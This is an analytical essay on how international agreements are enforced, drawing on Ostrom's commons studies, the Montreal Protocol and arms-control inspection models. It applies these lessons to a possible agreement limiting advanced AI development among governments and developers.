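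Independence is a strong assumption, and it may make a large group look less reliable than it is. Governments often cheat for shared reasons, such as a recession or a new technology that makes cheating more tempting. In an extreme case, there would be a 1% chance each year that everyone cheats at once, and nobody would cheat otherwise. The chance of full compliance for ten years would then be 90%, whether there were two actors or fifty. If half of each actor's risk came from shared causes and half from its own, the chance for fifty actors would be about 8%. But when violations come from a shared cause, few members may be left to enforce the agreement.

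An agreement's chance of lasting also depends on whether its members can repair the damage from a violation. If they can do so nine times out of ten, the 1% risk of a violation becomes a 0.1% risk of collapse, and an agreement among fifty has a 61% chance of lasting the decade. A fishery can survive some poaching, but an agreement on something that allows breakout may not survive its first violation, so the middle column is closer to the truth for such agreements.

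### A few strong enforcers, or many watchers

Barrett assumes identical countries, which leaves out the possibility that a few large actors might enforce the limits on everybody else. In the earlier example, no member of a group of fifty would give up 10 points to catch cheaters if each got an equal share of the benefit. But a member with a fifth of the total stake would get 20 points, so it would enforce the limits even if the other 49 contributed nothing. Enforcement then depends on the number of large actors, and small countries hardly affect it unless they become capable themselves. The drawback is that large actors are likely to write rules that suit them, and small ones can't do much if a large one cheats.

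Smaller members can also act together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, observe that people often punish free riders together when the cooperation this sustains is worth the effort. Most evolutionary models had assumed that each punisher acts alone.

More members can also make violations easier to detect. If each member has an independent 10% chance of noticing a given violation, a violator with one partner gets caught 10% of the time, but one with nine partners gets caught 61% of the time. In the terms used earlier, the fine needed to deter a gain of 2 points falls from 20 to a little over 3. But if every country has a fixed monitoring budget and spreads it evenly over the others, the chance of catching any one of them stays at about 10%. Additional monitors help most when watching one more suspect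 takes little extra effort, or when many members are watching only a few suspects.

### Counting the capable actors in AI

In late 2026 the most capable AI models come from three American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several other companies are close to matching them, including Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. That makes perhaps ten serious developers, but nearly all answer to one of two governments.

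Grouping many actors into a few blocs could make a bargain much easier. Schelling considers two equal blocs that each choose on behalf of their members, and finds that the many-player dilemma becomes a two-player game that may not be a dilemma. With some payoffs, each bloc will hold back regardless of what the other does, and with others it will hold back if the other does too. So the United States and China might manage an agreement that ten companies could not, provided that each government controls its own developers. If AI systems became capable actors themselves, the count would change again, and a thousand copies of one system would count as a single actor only if they acted as a bloc rather than bargaining separately.

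Matching a fixed level of capability is much easier than keeping up with the frontier. The largest training runs have become more expensive, while better algorithms and chips keep making it cheaper to match older models. Developers of open-weight models publish their trained parameters for anyone to download, and the best of these models are months behind the leaders. The number of companies at the frontier could therefore stay small while the number able to build a given dangerous system keeps growing.

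To see how fast this might happen, suppose a dangerous capability costs $1 billion to train when it first appears. The rates below are also assumptions.

| Cost each year, compared with the year before | Time until it costs $100 million | Time until it costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| One third | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| One tenth | 1 year | 2 years |

If the capability cost $100 million, many large companies and dozens of governments could afford it. At $10 million, thousands of organizations could. If the number of capable actors started at two and doubled every year, and each had a 1% chance of cheating each year, the chance that none of them cheated would be 54% over five years and 8% over seven.

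Access to advanced chips is a barrier to entry as well as money, because the chips come from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their finest features. A few governments could therefore reserve chips for developers inside an agreement, which is the kind of benefit that Barrett's model lacks. Their leverage would be limited, because chips already sold keep working, more efficient training needs fewer of them, and a country that expects to be cut off has a strong reason to build its own industry, as China is doing. Governments would also have to know where the chips are.

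How long a bargain among a few actors might remain possible depends mostly on what it is supposed to limit. If someone publishes or steals the parameters of a dangerous model, that period could be a few months. If every newcomer has to train its own model, it could be one to seven years, judging by the table. Tight control over chips might extend this to a decade. So might a pause at the frontier, because leading developers produce many of the methods that make training cheaper for everyone else. These figures are rough, but two to five years seems a reasonable planning assumption for an agreement that depends on having only a few capable actors.

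## How users of shared resources police one another

Some groups of farmers and fishers have kept shared water, pasture and fishing grounds going for generations while doing most of the policing themselves. A few of these groups have thousands of members, although in theory large groups should find it hard to restrain themselves. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), which helped Ostrom win the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, compares groups that succeeded with groups that failed. All of them used common-pool resources, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else.

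### Fishing by lottery in Alanya

In the early 1970s, the roughly 100 fishers at Alanya, the Turkish fishery mentioned earlier, crowded the best spots, cut off one another's fish and sometimes fought. The local fishing cooperative tried out new rules for more than a decade before it found a system that worked.

Every September the fishers of Alanya listed everyone with a license and all the named fishing sites, which were spaced so that a net at one site didn't block the fish heading for the next. They drew lots for starting positions. Each day every boat moved one site east until January and one site west after that, because the fish migrated through in one direction and later came back. This gave every boat a turn at the best sites. When there were more boats than sites, some crews had no site that day and mended nets or fished with longlines instead. In 1985 there were 40 boats for 37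 sites, according to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University.

Suppose a fisher with a poor site sneaks off to a good one. The fisher who has the good site that day will certainly turn up early to use it, so the person who loses most from the cheating is there to see it. He will defend his place, by force if necessary, and the others will back him because they want the same protection when their turn comes. The fishers gave a signed copy of the arrangement to the mayor and the local police each year, but they handled the few violations themselves at the coffeehouse.

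A daily catch limit would have been much harder to police. A boat that landed 250 kilos instead of 200 would take a little from everyone, unseen, and nobody would lose enough to make checking worthwhile. The rotation avoids the second-order free riding described earlier, because whoever confronts the cheat is protecting his own catch.

This type of lottery may also make cheating less attractive. Kaivanto (2018) models it as a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared random signal and nobody gains by ignoring the signal while the others follow it. If you expect another boat at the good site, you may end up with half a catch and a tangled net by going there. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does best by cheating while the others cooperate.

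The Alanya system settled who fished where but not how many people could fish, and the fishers had no regular forum for changing the rules. Ostrom rates it as fragile for both reasons. Contributors to the SES Library looked for later records of the fishery and found none, so although Alanya is good evidence of how mutual policing works, we can't learn much from it about how long such policing lasts.

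### Water thieves in medieval Spain

In May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two canals on the irrigated plain around Valencia met at a monastery to write down their rules, some of which were already centuries old. When water is short, farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order. Each can use as much water as he needs, provided he doesn't waste it, but anyone who isn't ready when his turn comes must wait for the next round. The next farmer in line therefore waits near his gate, where he can easily see whether the one before him is taking too long.

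The farmers also pay guards to patrol the canals. The farmers on each canal elect a head, called the syndic, to supervise the guards, and can remove him. Disputes go to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics of the other canals hear the case without lawyers and decide it on the spot.

Castellón had a similar system, and its books of fines survive from two years. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the fines were for trying to get water illegally, and the others were for damage such as flooding a road.

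Ostrom uses these books to estimate how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 farmers each had perhaps 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, and the books record around 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. The guards must have missed some thefts, and nobody knows how many. But if they caught only one theft in four, the true rate would still have been just over 3%.

The fines were usually a few pennies, far below the permitted maximum. Even if the guards had caught every thief, a fine would hardly have outweighed the value of a saved crop. Yet two-thirds of the people fined in a given year were fined only once. A few offended repeatedly, including one man who was accused of theft 13 times in 1486. Something besides the money must have kept most farmers honest.

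### Why small fines can be enough

Ostrom's explanation is that most users make a conditional commitment to follow the rules as long as most others do, except in a dire emergency. They therefore need to know how much cheating is going on, which gives them a selfish reason to watch their neighbors. Even a farmer who finds no cheating learns that others aren't taking advantage of his compliance.

A small fine makes sense because it damages the offender's reputation and also reassures him that the guards catch people, so his neighbors are probably complying too. A heavy fine on someone who nearly always follows the rules, but took water once to save his crop, might turn him against the arrangement. The penalty can rise if he does it again. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom discusses, it could go as far as banishment.

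Guards also need a reason to do their job. The Japanese guards could demand cash and sake from people they caught. The Swiss village of Törbel has regulated its alpine pasture since at least 1517. No one may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed over the winter, and the official who fined violators kept half the money. The cows were easy to count because each family's share of the summer's cheese depended on the number it sent.

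These practices differ greatly from the grim trigger, a strategy of permanent retaliation. Ostrom (2010), in *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that she and her colleagues found no group of users that relied on it.

How much cheating a group can tolerate depends on how much damage the cheating does. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village stole wood from the common forest. The inspectors kept quiet because they thought the problem was temporary, and the forest survived. But in another village, during a severe drought, a farmer who broke a dike could have ruined his neighbors. The guards were as tempted as anyone else, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the drought ended.

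### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful groups had in common. She found none that worked everywhere, so she looked for something more general and arrived at eight design principles, the last of which applies only to larger systems.

| Principle | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Outsiders take what the members have saved |
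| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Members waste effort or feel exploited |
| Users can help change the rules | Rules go out of date |
| Monitors are users, or answer to them | Cheats go unnoticed, or guards stop bothering |
| Penalties start low and rise with repeated or serious offenses | One lapse makes an enemy, or habitual cheats carry on |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Arguments about what counts as cheating turn into feuds |
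| Governments accept the users' right to make rules | A loser gets officials to overturn the rules |
| Nested enterprises: small groups run local matters and join in larger bodies for shared ones | Good rules at one level fail for lack of rules at another |

Ostrom called her list of principles speculative and did not claim that a group needs all of them. But the long-lived cases she studied had nearly all of the principles, and none of the clear failures had more than three.

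The fishing village of Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, was one of the failures, even though its fishers policed one another well. They hauled in huge nets from the beach, which had room for only two nets at a time. An elaborate rotation gave each net its turn at the best place and the best hour. Paul Alexander, who spent two years there, never saw a dispute about the order, although the village had three murders during his stay.

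The villagers could not keep out new nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a share brought in 1/160 of the catch. If two sons inherited one share and split it, each got 1/320. But if one of them kept the share and the other helped to build a new net, each got 1/168. Adding a net therefore benefited the family that did it, but harmed the village once many families did the same. The villagers could make good use of 20 to 30 nets on the beach. By 1971 they had about 100, and the average net went into the water only seven times that year.

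Most of the fishers wanted a limit on nets, and a national law of 1933 provided one. But local faction leaders used their political contacts to register more nets. When the other fishers restarted the rotation early so that the new nets never got a turn, the two sides fought at sea. Armed police then stayed in the village for weeks to make sure 24 new nets joined the rotation. A group that governs itself can still fail because an outside government takes sides in its disputes.

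### Testing the principles

Case studies can't easily separate the effects of different principles. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tried to separate them in laboratory experiments, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992). Eight players divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one that behaved like a fishery. A player who put more tokens into the shared investment got a larger share of its proceeds, but if the group put in too many, the total proceeds fell.

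The group earned the most when its members put a total of 36 tokens into the shared investment. Purely selfish players would put in 8 each, for a total of 64. The gain over the fixed return is proportional to X × (72 − X), where X is the total invested. This product is 1,296 at the best level and 512 at the selfish one, so selfish players would get about 40% of the possible gain. Players who could neither talk nor punish did even worse.

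In experiments Ostrom describes, players who shared an investment earned far more when they could talk face to face, although nothing bound them to their promises. When the group's total use was too high, they scolded everyone, since they couldn't see who had cheated. Players who couldn't talk but could pay to fine one another did so eagerly. Most of the fines went to people who had overused the shared investment, but a few looked like revenge. The fines reduced overuse, but their cost cancelled much of the benefit. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines reached 90% of the best possible result, even after paying for the fines.

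The last figure may slightly overstate how well self-made rules work, because the groups that chose to have fines may already have been more cooperative. A field experiment in Colombia avoids this problem by comparing villages under different conditions. In five villages, people playing a similar game about cutting trees could discuss it face to face. In another five, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. The villagers with the imposed rule took more than those who could talk. Weak outside enforcement like this may reduce people's own restraint while doing little to replace it.

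Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás compared the principles with 91 published case studies in a 2010 review. An earlier draft, which Ostrom summarizes, covered more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported the principles. The reviewers also proposed splitting three of the principles. For example, they separated monitoring the users from monitoring the condition of the resource, because a group may do one without the other.

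Ostrom thinks many of the critical studies rely on too rigid a reading of the principles. She may be right, but this defense is slightly worrying because a loose enough reading could fit almost any success after the fact.

Monitoring has the best support because the evidence for it doesn't rest only on interpretations of case studies. Across 178 groups of forest users, forests were denser where users did more monitoring, even after the researchers allowed for how well organized the groups were and how heavily they depended on the forest. Causation could partly run the other way, since users have more reason to guard a forest that is still dense. But a separate comparison of 163 forests found no difference in density between officially protected forests and the rest, which makes it hard to believe that legal protection does much by itself.

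### Whether it works beyond the village

The largest group in Ostrom's 1990 book had about 15,000 users, and each group was within a single country. Most members of her long-lived groups knew their neighbors, expected their children to farm the same land, and did not differ much in wealth or skills. Paul Stern adapted her principles to global commons and emerging technologies in 2011, but it remains uncertain how widely they apply. Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* treats their use for the oceans as an open question, because many of the principles came from small, tight-knit communities.

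Differences between members may matter more than how many there are. At Bodrum, along the coast from Alanya, about 400 fishers fell into six groups with different boats and interests, including small-boat fishers, trawler crews and charter captains. Almost any limit on fishing would have favored one group over another, and the fishers never agreed on one. States also have differing interests, which makes them more like the fishers of Bodrum than those of Alanya.

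Nested enterprises are the best way to manage a resource with many users. The farmers on each of Valencia's canals run their own affairs, and the syndics of seven canals meet to decide when everyone should switch to the rules for low water. Thousands of farmers can therefore bargain as seven parties. *Practicing Polycentric Governance* (Bruns 2018) describes a similar approach in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Villagers first organize in small settlements, because people there meet more often and are closer than in the larger official villages. They then use federations to deal with forests and river basins that no settlement could manage alone.

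Managing a shared resource through one central agency can fail. In San Bernardino County, California, a single agency tried to settle water rights across a huge desert region with 15 separate groundwater basins. The users disagreed even about whether all of the basins had a shortage, and the effort collapsed in 1974. Near Los Angeles, users reached agreements basin by basin, including in two basins with 700 or more users each.

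Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on self-governance*, find a general argument for having many centers in the work of Ostrom and her husband Vincent, who took it from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. Whoever regulates a complicated system needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways of going wrong. Independent groups can provide this variety by trying different rules and copying whatever works. The argument is persuasive for irrigation, where a bad rule ruins a harvest, but less so for weapons, where a group may not survive its mistakes long enough to learn from them.

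Nesting also doesn't settle who enforces agreements at the top level. The Los Angeles water users went to court to settle how much water each had a right to. Turkish law gave fishing cooperatives authority over local arrangements. Ostrom argues that groups that write their own agreements benefit from a reliable court to help enforce them. Nesting can reduce two hundred states to a handful of parties, but with no such court above them, those parties still have to rely on the threat of retaliation.

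### What could carry over to AI

An agreement on AI would probably have to be nested, with each government supervising its own developers and governments watching one another. The narrow supply chain for advanced chips could help establish boundaries.

Monitoring an agreement between rival AI powers would be harder. In a fishery with a catch limit, nobody has much reason to look for the boat that took too much. Rival AI powers have plenty of reason to look for violations, since each could lose badly if another broke the agreement, but they can't see inside one another's data centers. Alanya's fishers have a similar motive and can also see violations. One way to give AI powers a similar view would be to place inspectors from rival states in each other's largest facilities.

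Another option would be to copy the rotation directly. Developers would have to take turns using a shared cluster of computers for their largest training runs. A developer that overran its slot would delay the next one, which would notice immediately and complain. This would work only if nobody had a cluster of similar size elsewhere, and getting states to accept that condition might be harder than any of the monitoring.

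Light first penalties would suit late reports and small overruns. They would be too weak where a single violation could let one party break out of the limits before the others could respond, just as they would be for a village guarding its dikes in a drought.

Governments would also have less time to learn. Alanya's fishers took over ten years to get their rules right, even though there were only about 100 of them and they knew the resource well. If the number of capable actors in AI stays small for only a few years, governments will have to write rules that mostly work the first time.

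## How the Montreal Protocol used trade bans and payments

A country can stay out of a treaty and still enjoy what the members achieve, whereas a farmer on one of Valencia's canals can't reject the canal's rules and go on using its water. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case in which governments got around this problem. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Members agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, and the richer members later agreed to pay for the poorer ones to give them up.

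### Limits that members could tighten

The first limits were modest, requiring richer countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. The negotiators defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could calculate it from the records of customs offices and a few chemical companies, without inspecting products that contained CFCs.

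Under the current rules of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus. That majority must include most of the developing members and most of the others, and the decision binds every member, even those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The original plan was to halve CFC use. In 1990 the members agreed to end it in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996, with few exceptions.

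The trade rules also grew stricter. Under the 1987 version, which appears in *Article 4* from the Ozone Secretariat (the UN office that serves the treaty), members had a year after the treaty took effect to stop importing the chemicals from non-members. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products. Only developing members had to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members. In the current version of *Article 4*, the export ban covers every member.

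A country that hasn't joined the protocol can still trade with members if it keeps to the limits and submits data to prove it, so the trade penalty applies only to non-members that don't do both. A member that rejects the limits on a particular chemical is treated as a non-member for that chemical, so each amendment carries its own trade penalty.

### How a trade ban can tip countries into a treaty

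Scott Barrett's model of treaty size implies that large treaties achieve little when members can't exclude outsiders from the benefits. He argues that banning trade with outsiders can reverse this result, because outsiders lose more trade as more countries join. Once enough countries have joined, the rest lose more by staying out than by joining, so they join too.

Suppose there are 20 identical countries. Joining the treaty costs each one $6 million a year, after subtracting what it gains from its own restraint. Members don't trade the restricted goods with outsiders, and each lost trading partner costs a country $1 million a year.

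| Other countries already in | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $25 million | Stay out |
| 5 | $5 million | $20 million | Stay out |
| 12 | $12 million | $13 million | Stay out |
| 13 | $13 million | $12 million | Join |
| 19 | $19 million | $6 million | Join |

No country wants to join first, because it would give up all 19 of its trading partners. But a country that expects at least 13 others to be members will join too, so the two stable outcomes are no members and all 20. If each country's restraint is worth $1 million to each of the others, full membership leaves everyone $13 million better off than no treaty. But a trade ban can also hold a harmful treaty together. If each country's restraint is worth nothing to the others, full membership is still stable, and everyone is $6 million worse off than with no treaty.

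To ease the fear of going first, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. In the example, a minimum of 14 members would work, because signing early would cost a country nothing until enough others had signed. Payments also help. If the existing members covered $4 million of each newcomer's $6 million cost, a country would join once it expected 11 other members, instead of 13.

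Outsiders also have to believe that members will enforce a ban despite its cost to them. Barrett argues that the members had good reason to do so, because without the ban, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts. The members' chemical companies also welcomed having fewer foreign competitors.

It is hard to say how much the trade bans increased the treaty's membership. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members agreed to set up a fund for poorer countries. Both had huge home markets and could make their own CFCs, so the bans threatened them less than they threatened small importers. The bans probably mattered most to small countries, and the fund to large poor ones.

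### Extra time and money for poorer countries

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person got ten extra years to meet the original limits. The Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in 1990, pays the additional cost of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. Three UN agencies, the World Bank or individual donor governments manage the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

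The members used a similar approach for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 gives each group of countries its own timetable for reducing them.

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
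| India, Pakistan, several Gulf states and a few others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023. Yet the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment doesn't start until 2033. Some governments may have ratified because they expected the ban, but the number of early ratifications suggests that money, available substitutes and the habit of cooperation were major reasons.

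Paying for restraint creates its own commitment problem, because a poor country's limits last indefinitely while donors renegotiate their contributions every three years. An expert panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, or 41% to 57% of the estimated need. The Ozone Secretariat notes that $335 million of this was left over from earlier years. Poorer countries have some leverage, since the treaty acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on the financial help they get.

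### What happens when a country misses its limits

Each member reports its production, imports and exports every year, and a committee of ten members reviews possible violations. Any member can raise concerns about another, and a country that expects to miss a limit can report itself. The usual response begins with technical or financial help and can proceed to warnings and then suspension of treaty rights, including the right to trade the chemicals with other members. The penalties rise gradually, much as in the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied.

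Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports and linked financial aid to its progress. Donors then helped pay to close its factories, and production ended in 2000, almost five years late. Russia stayed in the treaty throughout, whereas Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it faced a penalty and was offered no help.

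Governments still care who sits on the committee. IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations, reported that a dispute over which country would represent Eastern Europe held up proceedings at the members' 2025 meeting.

### How the ozone layer is doing

Every country recognized by the UN has joined the treaty, and together they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Measured against the level before the ozone hole appeared, the amount of these substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 edition of the Scientific Assessment, which researchers produce every four years, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040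 elsewhere. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of this year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual winds around Antarctica, and estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

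The ozone layer may recover more slowly even if nobody cheats, because the treaty doesn't limit chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators had assumed that only about 0.5% of this material would escape, but these emissions are now slowing the recovery (Reimann, Western and colleagues, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, 2026). Together with debris from spacecraft, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In 2025, members postponed a decision on the exemption.

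### The factories that went back to CFC-11

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty prohibited nearly all of it worldwide from 2010. The amount in the air should have kept falling at a predictable rate, but NOAA's measuring stations showed the decline slowing.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, or roughly 25%. The increase didn't fit what was known about past production, which counted against faster leaks from old foam and refrigerators as the explanation. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of it. But the gap in concentration between the northern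 and southern hemispheres had widened, and at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases. The evidence pointed to new, unreported production, probably in eastern Asia. Co-author Matt Rigby notes in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that other data later supported the finding.

Within weeks, undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In May 2019 Rigby, Sunyoung Park and their colleagues traced part of the increase using stations in South Korea and Japan that pick up polluted air from China. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. That increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, partly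 because large areas of the world have no suitable station upwind or downwind of their factories.

China's government raided factories and tightened its inspections. In 2021 Montzka, Park and their colleagues reported that emissions had fallen sharply in 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to about their pre-2013 level by 2019. The other members never had to impose trade sanctions.

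Scientists took between five and six years to publish evidence of the violation, and another year to trace part of it. With the payoffs used earlier and one round a year, a six-year lag deters cheating only if the discount factor is at least 0.89, which is higher than the government's 0.86 in the earlier example. The delay was tolerable because a few years of extra CFC-11 did limited damage, and because the cheats appear to have been private companies whose profits were worth little to the Chinese state compared with its reputation. The treaty's own reporting system had missed them because illegal production goes unreported.

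Detection could become harder. The WMO has warned that the global network for monitoring ozone is shrinking (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026). In November 2026, members failed to agree on new stations for monitoring the chemicals. At the same meeting they discussed HFC-23, another gas whose amount in the air doesn't match what countries report, but agreed only to encourage governments to share data voluntarily and to ask scientists for more analysis.

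### Why climate change has been harder

CFCs were unusually easy to restrict. A few chemical companies made most of them and could earn money from the replacements. Cheating brought no military advantage. Members allowed exemptions where good substitutes were missing, as with some asthma inhalers.

The United States, the largest consumer, also had reason to act alone. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the country cut its use and no other country followed, Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Restraint was worthwhile for the United States whatever other countries did, so it didn't face a prisoner's dilemma, the purest form of harmful competition. The treaty still had to bring in countries with less to gain and stop production from moving to them.

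Greenhouse gases come from power stations, farms, vehicles and steelworks in every country, and deep cuts are much more expensive than they were for ozone-depleting chemicals. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no trade penalty for those that leave or fall short. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, estimates that the world will warm by about 2.6°C if countries carry out all their current pledges, compared with well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation. Stiell heads the UN's climate secretariat, so he isn't a neutral judge of what that cooperation has achieved. At the 2026 summit, countries couldn't reach consensus even on the main political statement.

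In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small, uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations with 15 regions, no climate coalition was stable without a penalty, but tariffs of a few percent were enough to bring most regions into a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. At much higher carbon prices, tariffs of that size no longer worked, because regions saved more by staying out than the tariffs cost them.

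A climate club would also have to penalize trade in general, whereas the ozone treaty cut off trade in only a narrow group of chemicals and products. Outsiders would probably retaliate with their own tariffs, and large outsiders could do real damage. A treaty on plastics would be more like the ozone treaty, and *non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* proposes that negotiators consider a complete ban on imports of plastic materials and products from non-members.

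### How AI compares with CFCs

Advanced AI, like CFCs, has few producers, and members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. They could also reward countries that don't build powerful systems, perhaps with cheap access to the members' models. The protocol's voting rule for tightening limits would be worth copying, since limits on AI will go out of date quickly and ratifying a new treaty each time would be too slow.

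The other conditions are mostly missing for AI. DuPont could stop making CFCs and sell a substitute for the same refrigerators, but a company that agrees not to build the most capable AI system may have nothing comparable to sell. Cheating could bring a large military advantage. Acting alone also looks less attractive than it did for the United States in 1988, because a country that holds back by itself is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. Monitoring would be harder too, because a secret training run leaves no trace in the air, whereas CFC-11 from a factory in Shandong eventually reaches an instrument in Hawaii. Six years of undetected cheating, which the ozone layer could survive, might decide an AI race.

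Tipping also works less well when two countries matter much more than the rest. In the example with 20 equal countries, an outsider eventually loses nearly all its trading partners. If China or the United States stayed out of an AI agreement, it would still have a vast home market, its own developers and probably some allies. China's growing chip industry further weakens the threat of exclusion. Trade bans and payments could therefore do a lot to bring smaller countries into an agreement between the two, but neither is likely to accept limits on a technology with military uses unless it believes the other is complying.

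## Why arms control works for some weapons and fails for others

Armed forces cost $2.7 trillion in 2016, about 2.2% of what the world produced. Rivals could agree to spend less, but each fears that the other would cheat in secret. In principle, they could remove that fear by opening their bases and factories to one another's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do so because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting.

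### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In this model, one state can arm and another watches it. Without a deal, the first state arms in secret, and the watcher either tolerates this or responds with weapons, sanctions or war. With a deal, the first state holds back and the watcher offers it better terms in their dispute. The deal can fail if the watcher catches cheating too rarely to deter it, or if the watcher learns so much from inspections that it would rather attack or race ahead.

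An example with invented numbers shows how these two problems interact. Suppose a state gains 30 points by arming unnoticed and loses 20 if its rival catches it. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 60%. Satellites and spies give the rival a 30% chance of catching it, so inspections have to supply the rest. Suppose also that the rival will attack if inspections raise its chance of winning a war by more than 10 percentage points. If every extra 10 points of detection add 2 points to the rival's chance of winning, the two states can agree on any detection rate from 60% to 80%. If they add 5 points, the rival will attack once detection exceeds 50%, which is below the 60% needed to deter cheating, so no deal is possible.

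The model predicts that states will agree to limit weapons without inspections where satellites and spies are enough to detect cheating. Where they aren't, states will accept inspections that reveal little beyond whether a state is complying, but they won't agree to limits if the necessary inspections would reveal too much.

If inspections revealed whether a state was complying and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the earlier discussion of breakout, the victim noticed the violation a round late. A state with perfect information about compliance would notice at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty, so signing would not have left it worse off. This argument is less convincing if the state has dismantled its own weapons under the treaty, because it would then start from further behind.

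Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods need the most intrusive inspections. Warships are therefore easier to limit than cyber weapons, and AI models would presumably be more like cyber weapons. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads is easier to police than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when everyone has a hundred. It is also safer to inspect the large plants that make nuclear material than the military bases where engineers might turn it into bombs.

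### Battleships, missiles and Saddam's palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies, so the naval treaties didn't need inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly, so limits on these would have required inspectors. Allied inspectors in Germany had already shown that such inspections were possible. But Britain refused to accept them on its own territory because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were, and it feared France would then stop believing its promise of protection.

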